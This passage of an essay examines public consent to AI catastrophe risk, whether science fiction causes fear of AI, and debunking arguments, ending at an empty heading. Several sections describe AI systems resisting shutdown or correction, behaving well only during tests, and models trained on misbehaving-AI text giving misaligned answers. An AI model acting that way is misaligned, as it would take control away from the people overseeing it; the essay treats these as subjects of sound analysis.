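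That limit depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The model also counts only people alive now, and it compares only launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay while safety research continues, he often finds that waiting is worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years.

If Bostrom is right about the benefits, AI development looks more like the drive to hospital than the pursuit of a fortune. But his comparison with surgery counts against going ahead without consent, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly worth the risk. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000.

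Some people would accept the risk. One reader told Häggström that they would accept a 1 per cent risk and think seriously about 20. Häggström answered that people should at least have the chance to give or refuse permission, and the reader warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted. The need for consent is a reason to ask people, but the reader is right that they may not refuse. A ban would also be imposed on people who didn't choose it, including terminally ill patients who would gladly take the risk.

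Another reply is that people choose to use AI every day. By February 2023 a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, which Aaronson called the fastest product launch in the history of the internet. This is good evidence that people want what AI offers. But customers can accept risks only for themselves, and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Agreeing to use today's product also isn't the same as agreeing that the company should build a much more powerful one.

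Aaronson also asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet. Nobody did, and few people now wish that someone had stopped them. His examples show that a lack of individual consent isn't enough to make a technology wrong to release, which fits Hansson's dilemma. They are weaker precedents for a risk of extinction, because societies could still bring in speed limits and driving tests after seeing what cars did to pedestrians.

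The most serious reply is that elected governments allow AI development. Citizens don't vote on each new medicine or nuclear reactor, and we don't usually say their risks lack democratic consent. If governments have knowingly permitted the AI race, the companies may already have the kind of consent Häggström wants.

How much this proves depends on whether governments are doing what voters asked. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives some reason for doubt in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. He cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely American voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a hand in AI policy. Congress almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation, but President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which was a priority for the industry. Representatives may sometimes overrule public opinion, and voters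 can punish them for it later. But American voters can't consent on behalf of people in other countries, and only about 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States, where the leading companies are based.

### Evidence of consent and refusal

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a short petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would continue until the public accepted it too. The statement doesn't define buy-in or include a way to measure it.

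More than 71,000 people signed the petition, including Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatures show that people from across the political spectrum object, but not how common the objection is, because people who support the race had no petition to sign.

The institute also commissioned a national poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since people who decline to endorse the current approach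 may simply be unsure. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK, and that "We did", but the poll covered only Americans. It is still evidence against consent in the country where it matters most, though it comes from an organisation with a position to promote.

The American elections of November 2026 gave voters a more direct say, but mostly about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed the centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most voters nationally, including most Republicans,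 opposed a new one in their area.

It is less clear how much AI mattered in the races for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills quotes, found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 per cent. The two results may be compatible, because a voter can call many issues major but has only one main reason for their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

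People who opposed data centres talked about electricity bills, water and surveillance. One campaign adviser told a webinar held by Mills's magazine, *Newsweek*, that voters weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". In the local votes, people refused consent to local harms. But the elections aren't evidence that voters consented to the risk of AI catastrophe or refused it, because the question wasn't on any ballot. The elections also didn't meet Häggström's standard, because AI risk wasn't at the centre of the campaign.

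### How small a risk would be trivial

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, although their report still described further work as "highly desirable". The project went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but, as Häggström points out, the people in charge didn't know it then. As far as they could tell, they were secretly taking a small risk with everyone's life.

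A risk can be an imposition even if the danger later turns out to have been zero, because that depends on what the people taking the risk had reason to believe. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. A company whose leader believes that figure and keeps developing AI is, by his own estimate, imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it, even if sceptics find the figure absurd.

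The complaint about consent becomes trivial if the risk is small enough. Häggström wouldn't object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that an AI model ends civilisation, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, because across eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Equivalent in ordinary deaths worldwide |
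|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | About 15 months |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Just over an hour |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Less than a second |

A sensible cut-off is about 1 in 10 billion, where the expected number of deaths falls below one. A new motorway probably imposes more expected deaths than that on people who never agreed to it. The cut-off has to apply to all of a programme's releases combined, for the reason Häggström gives about repetition. It would be far lower if we also counted the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. It can only be approximate, because Häggström warns that decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast harms.

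Nobody should be able to use the cut-off to stop a project by inventing a one-in-a-billion disaster, either. A complaint needs some evidence that the danger is more than a bare possibility. For AI, that includes the failures of control in 2026 and the developers' own warnings. Given such evidence, the complaint holds across a wide range of probability estimates. Aaronson's estimate of 2 per cent is 200 million times the cut-off. If that is a thousand times too high, the risk is 1 in 50,000, which still means 160,000 expected deaths among people who were not asked for their consent.

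## Testing whether science fiction produces the fear

In his book, the defence analyst Paul Scharre wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films (quoted in ICDS, 2018). Nobody can rerun history without the films, but if fiction produces the fear, people who watch more science fiction should be more afraid of AI, and reminding people of the films should make them more afraid. People who have never come across such stories should be the least afraid.

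Some researchers treat the influence of films as settled. *Great Expectations?*, a paper on social robots, observes that people worry about losing control of robots or being replaced by them, and that these fears match typical science-fiction plots. But they would also match if the fears shaped the plots, because screenwriters look for subjects that trouble people. Losing control of a powerful machine would be a good reason for fear as well as a good plot.

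### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test the effects of having seen films and of being reminded of them, and described the results for Good Authority. They asked people which of a list of hit films and franchises they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to fire. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had the films in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons.

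Neither the wording nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". In the later survey, however, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people. Answering the film questions first increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers.

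The devoted viewers' reaction is some of the best evidence that fiction has an effect, because they were randomly assigned to get the reminder or not. The result still needs to be replicated, since a difference that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. The lack of an effect on everyone else is also less conclusive than it seems, because most Americans may already think of the Terminator when they hear about autonomous weapons, in which case the words "killer robots" would not bring anything new to mind.

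When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that opposition comes mostly from "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves". That is probably right, although people don't always know what has influenced them.

Opposition to autonomous weapons also differs from dread of extinction. People may oppose these weapons because they could hit the wrong target, because nobody would be responsible for the mistake, or because a machine shouldn't decide who dies. Someone could believe all of this and still think AI will never threaten humanity as a whole. So even if films strongly affect attitudes to autonomous weapons, that wouldn't show whether films produce fear of AI catastrophe.

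### What viewers think of AI

The most direct evidence linking science fiction viewing to fear comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which covered 1,541 adults in May 2015. Researchers measured fear by combining answers to four questions about robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income and employment, viewing explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in fear.

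Other fears were much better predictors. Fear of AI and robots had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.36 with fear of drones, so some people may be more fearful than others in general. The question about viewing also combined science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, which could hide a stronger effect of films about AI.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Science-fiction viewing had no significant overall relationship with support for AI in March, or with changes in support by the autumn. This seems to conflict with a University of Delaware announcement in which Brewer called science-fiction fans "particularly favorable toward developing AI technology". The difference may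 arise because the 2022 analysis adjusted for education, trust in scientists, technology news and other influences, and fans may like AI because of factors like these rather than because of the fiction they watch.

Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Thirteen per cent mentioned a danger and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 1 per cent mentioned both, which is about what one would expect if the two were unrelated. Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to mention a danger. But many answers were only a word or two, and someone who wrote "Terminator" may well have had a danger in mind.

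Groups of viewers differed in ways the overall result did not show. The table gives predicted support for AI in autumn 2020, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Rarely or never watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

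Viewing was associated with more support among people who followed technology news, but with much less support among people who often talked about technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI in 2020, made menacing films seem implausible, while people kept returning to those films in conversation because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Together, the interactions between viewing, news and conversation explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support.

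The link between watching science fiction and supporting a technology is clearer for more speculative technologies. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics questioned 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both, even though the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned as servants and tortured with electric shocks.

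People can support a technology and still fear it, though. In a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, science-fiction viewers were more likely both to support AI art and to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Films may make people take both the promise and the dangers of a technology more seriously.

### Why surveys of viewers can't settle the cause

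Films about AI may attract people who already worry about it, as well as people who love technology and watch for the gadgets. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compared attitudes in different countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science was the most consistent predictor of favourable views of AI. If that belief also draws people to science fiction, fans will tend to favour AI even if the films haven't changed their views.

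Fear could also be a cause of the films. Szollosy (2015), in *Why are we afraid of robots?*, argues that imaginary robots reveal a good deal about "contemporary society's anxieties" because people project those anxieties onto them. On this view, studios make films about rogue machines because audiences are already uneasy about technology. Surveying the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, makes it easier to tell whether the fear or the viewing came first, but it can't rule out some other trait that leads people both to watch science fiction and to change their minds about AI.

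A weak correlation doesn't prove that films have no effect. Asking people how often they watch science fiction lumps together *WALL-E* and *The Terminator*, although one might reassure viewers and the other frighten them. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* used a better measure. It asked visitors to a London film event which of twelve named films they had seen, half with mostly likeable robots and half with menacing ones.

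The prediction that people unexposed to fiction about AI are less afraid is the hardest to test, because there are so few such people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Many of that 19 per cent will have picked up the plots from jokes and conversation. If nearly everyone knows the story, comparing heavy and light viewers will miss any effect the story has had on both groups.

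### Experiments with films and pictures

Experimenters can avoid the problem of choice by randomly assigning what people watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students one of two full-length films. Some watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists investigate a man who says he is inventing a time machine.

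Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by a point on a five-point scale, and almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots felt the machines suited them better, and those who felt this way were more willing to use them. Both of these relationships are only correlations, however, and an experiment with 56 people could easily miss a moderate overall effect.

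The film was also gentle, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have a more negative effect. Their experiment is good evidence that a single film can leave people with lasting ideas about a machine they have never encountered, but it does not show whether *The Terminator* leaves people with lasting fear.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with menacing images that was part of the March 2020 survey. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both, and some neither. Each person also saw pictures of home assistants, friendly robots or film villains, or no pictures. The villains were Ultron, from the Avengers films, and a Terminator robot beside the Skynet logo. Everyone then said how much they supported developing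 AI, funding research on it and banning it.

The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The text had a small effect, with average support of 2.59 out of 4 after the hopeful message and 2.41 after the frightening one. The effects of text and pictures also depended slightly on each other. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening message, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the home assistants with the hopeful message.

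The two groups behind that half-point gap differed in both text and picture, and they were the extremes of 16 groups of roughly 120 people each, so the gap does not measure the effect of a film image. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI may need text to interpret a picture. If so, a Terminator image does little by itself but can reinforce a warning people are already reading. Such warnings are much more common now than in 2020, so the same images might have more effect today.

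But vividness doesn't always change opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used personalised simulations to make two long-term risks feel closer to people, one involving science funding and the other satellite cybersecurity. Both risks did come to feel closer, but attitudes to satellite security shifted by more than half a standard deviation, and attitudes to science funding by less than a fifth of one. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people may already have made up their minds about it. AI is now constantly in the news, so opinions about it could be similarly hard to change.

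### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Experiments measure how much people's answers change but reveal little about how people use films when they think about AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied this in *Envisioning AI futures* by interviewing 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None was taking a science or technology degree or working in IT. The researchers interviewed half of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

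The interviewers asked each student to imagine a good future and a bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This let Vicsek and Pinter distinguish the futures students could imagine from the ones they expected.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had also brought it up unprompted. One student told the interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

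Students easily imagined bad futures. They described uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world that no longer needed people, and about a third of the students used a film as shorthand. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare or robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of hopeful stories.

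Students mostly didn't consider the futures they could picture most easily the most likely, contrary to what the availability heuristic would suggest. They thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, if they expected them at all. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The students found a moderately good future, in which robots made daily life easier, more achievable.

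These answers count against the idea that films simply make people expect what they depict, but they don't rule out a weaker effect. Students who thought a machine uprising unlikely might have thought it even less likely, or never considered it, if they had grown up without the films. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of students who had grown up without them.

Films also made a few students less afraid of AI and more positive about it, because these students found the films so relentlessly negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect, and add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. If science fiction frightens some people and makes others sceptical, its average effect could be close to zero even though it has influenced both groups.

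The figure of 50 out of 60 is much higher than the 11 per cent of Americans who mentioned science fiction to Brewer and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. The Americans wrote down the first thing that came to mind. The students talked for at least half an hour and had to picture a terrible future with robots in it, and films are the obvious source for that. Mentioning a film also doesn't prove that it caused the fear. For example, a person who calls a government Orwellian may have disliked surveillance before they read *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

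Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. We would expect this if people rely on fiction when they haven't used a technology and on better evidence once they have some experience. But experience didn't reassure everyone, since some students thought rapid progress had made the films look more realistic.

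The two sets of interviews involved different people, so nobody knows whether any student changed their mind. Vicsek and Pinter also acknowledge that 60 students in one city can't represent the public, and that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others. And people can change the examples they use without becoming more or less afraid.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the effect of resembling a film with the effect of a morally important feature on fear of AI catastrophe. An experimenter could do this with four versions of one scenario, in which an AI system that runs a country's electricity grid stops obeying its operators. Two versions would resemble a film and two wouldn't. In one version of each pair, people would never regain control, and in the other they would regain it within a month. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random,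 and rate their fear from 0 to 100.

*Position* (2024) reports a study of 134 highly rated science-fiction films, in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanlike shape. In the usual plot, the machines are self-aware, want to survive and come into conflict with humans. A humanlike body is mostly a matter of appearance, but a wish to survive can make a system resist being switched off, which makes it harder to control. The film-like versions should therefore differ from the others only in appearance, for instance by giving the system a metal body and glowing eyes instead of presenting it as ordinary software. All four versions should state the same probability, number of deaths and behaviour by the system.

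Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The figures below are invented averages on the 100-point scale.

| If fear depends on ... | Film-like, permanent | Film-like, recoverable | Ordinary, permanent | Ordinary, recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permanence only | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| resemblance to a film only | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| both, separately | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| both, each strengthening the other | 75 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
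| permanence, with a boomerang effect | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

In the top row, permanence adds 20 points whether or not the scenario resembles a film. In the second row, people fear a recoverable failure as much as a permanent one, which would be strong evidence for the fiction explanation. In the fourth row, permanence adds 30 points to a film-like scenario but only 10 to an ordinary one. That would fit Bingaman and colleagues' suggestion that a menacing image and a menacing message reinforce each other.

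If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points between film-like and ordinary scenarios. It would need about 4,500 people to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how much permanence affects ratings in the two kinds of scenario.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read matched sets of facts about an AI called Corion. One experiment varied Corion's autonomy, another varied its sentience, and both measured how much harm people expected from it. The same method would work for permanence. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential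 risk. But the texts had different authors and made different arguments, so a difference in the experts' reactions couldn't be attributed to vividness.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on describing AI in human terms, included a safeguard that would be useful in the missing experiment. A "Doomsday" group read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that one reading session could change people's views at all. If a similar group in the missing experiment became no more afraid, finding no difference between the four scenarios would mean very little.

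After rating their fear, participants should also rate how likely the scenario seems. A film-like scenario might frighten people more because it is vivid and less because it seems far-fetched, and a fear rating alone would combine the two effects. A separate group should judge how much each version resembles a film and how permanent the damage is, to confirm that the experimenter has changed one without changing the other.

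Reading about a disaster is still very different from facing one. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) accept that experiments on technologies that don't exist yet face serious threats to validity, and suggest that researchers may need unconventional, immersive methods. For this experiment, that could mean a simulated news broadcast instead of a page of text.

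The four scenarios would also test only whether resemblance to a film affects people's fear as they read, not how years of watching films have affected it. To get closer to that, the experimenter could randomly assign half the participants to watch *The Terminator* two weeks beforehand. If the film made no difference, one more viewing probably has little effect on people who already know the story, but they might still have been less afraid if they had never known it.

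## Deciding whether a fictional source discredits a fear

Suppose somebody ran the missing experiment and found that films do make people more afraid of AI. To conclude from this that the fear deserves no attention, a critic would need a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief or feeling is unjustified because its cause has no connection with the truth. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The reader should then stop believing it.

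Applied to AI catastrophe, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People fear AI catastrophe because of stories.
2. Writers shape those stories to be dramatic, whatever the real risk is.
3. Therefore, the fear gives no reason to believe in the risk.

### Whether stories cause the fear

The first premise is doubtful as a claim about the public in general, since surveys have found only weak links between watching science fiction and fearing AI. It could still be true of a particular person. But finding a film in that person's past isn't enough to discredit the fear, because, as Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, every belief has some causes that are unrelated to the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Such a cause discredits a belief only if it rules out any influence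 that does track the truth.

Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he could later have found good reasons for it and kept believing it because of them. Similarly, a teenager might start worrying about AI because of a film, and still worry as an adult because of what AI agents did in 2026.

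Something like this may have happened with asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls that a comet struck Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, and work on asteroid defence won political support around the same time. The films may have helped, but nobody had to rely on them for evidence, because astronomers could look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes.

People who look for reasons after becoming afraid can fool themselves, though. Kahane distinguishes finding a good justification from rationalising, in which the original bias also affects which reasons a person accepts. Someone frightened by a film might accept a weak argument for doom because it fits their fear. One way to check is to give them an equally weak argument about a danger that doesn't frighten them and see whether they accept that too.

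### Whether stories ignore the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed writers on AI, offers one of the best defences of the second premise. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he warns against treating films as evidence about the future. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, so he clearly doesn't think that rejecting films as evidence shows AI is safe.

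Yudkowsky argues that even a careful storyteller can't write a forecast, because stories don't contain probabilities. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. An author has to pick one weapon, and each choice like this makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true. If a plot has ten independent details, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

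He also thinks people treat films as if they were history. When someone suggests building a very intelligent AI, others reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. They use the film as a precedent, though they don't believe it is a prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same thing. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, and Yudkowsky indignantly objected that the character had lost most of his hardware before realising that he was arguing about a fictional person.

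The political scientist Daniel Drezner is more forgiving. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he argues that people turn to fiction because history contains so few examples of world-ending events, and he is surprised that they don't do it more often. This explains why people rely on fiction, but invented events aren't evidence even when real cases are scarce.

Still, the second premise is too strong if it means that stories have no connection with the risk. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, argues that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. Philosophers would call this a common-cause reply, in which one fact explains both the belief and the thing believed. Korman shows why such replies matter for beliefs about the future. Tomorrow's sunrise can't cause anyone to expect it today, but the expectation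 is reasonable because the laws of nature explain both.

An AI catastrophe would be in the future, so it can't cause people's fear now. Anything that causes both the fear and the catastrophe would have to exist already, such as the fact that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the agent off. A screenwriter can notice this as easily as a philosopher can. But screenwriters also use ideas that make good plots and never come true, so a story is a reason to investigate a danger but only a very weak reason to believe in it.

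Stories might even add to the risk. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), suggests that AI models sometimes behave unethically in experiments because they are role-playing the rogue machines in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a version of this idea by training small language models on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned answers on related test questions from 45 to 51 per cent, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 per cent.

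Those documents were written for the experiment, and a bad answer to a test question is very far from a catastrophe. The result also doesn't support a fear that comes from a film, because someone afraid of Skynet would be just as afraid if no developer had ever trained a model on the script.

### What the argument takes away

If both premises are true of someone, their fear gives them no reason to believe in the danger, but the danger could still be real. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative", and Korman notes that a debunked belief may be true by chance. Suppose a person's evidence supports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, but films have pushed their estimate up to 30 per cent. They should return to 5 per cent, not zero. To show that the chance is zero or close to it, a critic has to examine the technology. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* takes the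 right approach. It opens with the "sci-fi cliché" of murderous AI, then considers extinction on its merits and finds that it wouldn't be easy to cause.

The argument also fails against people who have independent reasons for their fear. Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, makes a similar point about religion: psychological explanations might debunk religious belief if it came from instinct alone, but most believers also rely on arguments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the main argument for fearing a rogue AI. It combines Bostrom's point about staying switched on with the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want an AI system to do. According to this argument, when people notice a mistake in what they specified and try to correct it, the system will resist, and if it has made itself far more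 intelligent than they are, it will probably win.

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found that he couldn't eat. His story illustrates how hard it is to specify a goal. The story is fictional, but the point makes just as much sense without it. This suggests testing any argument about AI by removing the story and checking whether a reason remains.

A reason can pass that test and still be a bad one. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned system would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. If these critics are right, the case for doom is weak because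 of gaps in the reasoning, and it would be equally weak if nobody had ever made a film about AI.

Someone whose reasons for fear are independent of fiction should also be able to say what would have to happen before the fear came true. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A person who follows progress on those abilities has a basis for fear other than fiction.

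### Two people and an off switch

Debunkers often ask whether a person would still hold a belief if it were false. Thurow explains why this test can be unfair to reasonable people. A drunk person who throws a dart backwards over their shoulder is right to expect a miss, but they would expect one even on the rare throw that hits the bullseye. Similarly, a person who weighs the evidence about AI carefully could be afraid today even if no catastrophe ever comes. A fairer test is whether their fear would change if something they can examine now were different.

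Two hypothetical people, Nadia and Peter, both saw *The Terminator* when they were 12 and have feared military AI ever since. Their government installs an AI system to watch for missile launches, and both fear that it will start a war and that nobody will be able to stop it. Independent engineers then switch the system off 500 times without warning, sometimes during a simulated attack. It stops within a second every time, and human crews take over.

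Nadia becomes much less afraid of this system. She still worries about more capable ones, and says she would worry about this one again if an updated version were slow to shut down. Peter agrees that the tests were fair but is as afraid as before. He says the system must be hiding its intentions because it stopped, but he would also have called it dangerous if it had resisted.

The same film started both fears, but it discredits only Peter's, because Nadia's fear now depends on whether people can stop the system and Peter's does not. He is like the doting mother in Kahane's example, who admires what her son does but would admire the opposite just as much.

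Peter could reply that a system might behave well only during tests. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk make that a serious worry. But then he should be able to describe a better test, perhaps one the system couldn't tell apart from real use, and he should relax somewhat if the system passed it. His feelings may also change more slowly than his beliefs, like those of a nervous passenger who knows the plane is safe. If he no longer expects a war and would vote to keep the system, the tests have changed his mind even though he still feels afraid.

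Nadia shouldn't relax completely either. With no failures in 500 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which is worrying for a system that could start a nuclear war.

### How much of *The Terminator* fits the serious argument

People sometimes use *The Terminator* as an insult. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Many people who fear AI catastrophe deny that their fears resemble the film. The journalist Kelsey Piper has said that real AI risk doesn't look much like a film in which robots develop a deep loathing for humanity.

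Skluug replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first *Terminator* film, a character says Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This is close to the serious argument, in which a system resists people because they could stop it from reaching its goal. Skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

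| In the *Terminator* films | In the serious argument |
|---|---|
| The military lets Skynet run its defences without human decisions | Similar: people may give critical tasks to systems they can't control |
| Skynet attacks because people threaten its operation | Similar: staying switched on is useful for almost any goal |
| Skynet learns at a "geometric rate" | Roughly similar: a system may rapidly improve itself |
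| Skynet becomes self-aware | Unnecessary: a system can be dangerous without being conscious |
| Humans fight the machines and have a real chance of winning | Different: a superintelligent system would probably win easily |
| A cyborg travels back in time | No equivalent |

The Terminator plot also has no equivalent of Midas's badly worded wish, the example Swoboda and colleagues begin with. The robots' metal bodies matter less than either side tends to assume. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* calls the question of whether AI can control a body "a red herring", because Skynet is dangerous for launching a nuclear first strike.

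Despite these similarities, the film isn't evidence of how a real system would behave, because Skynet fights back only because the screenwriters decided it would. But the similarities do mean that nobody can refute the serious argument by saying it sounds like *The Terminator*. Skluug reduces that argument to two claims, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. If each claim had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 4. Adding ten independent plot details with even odds would cut the chance to 1 in 4,096. Someone can therefore be right to dismiss the whole plot as absurd without having answered the two claims.

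### Dangers that make bad films

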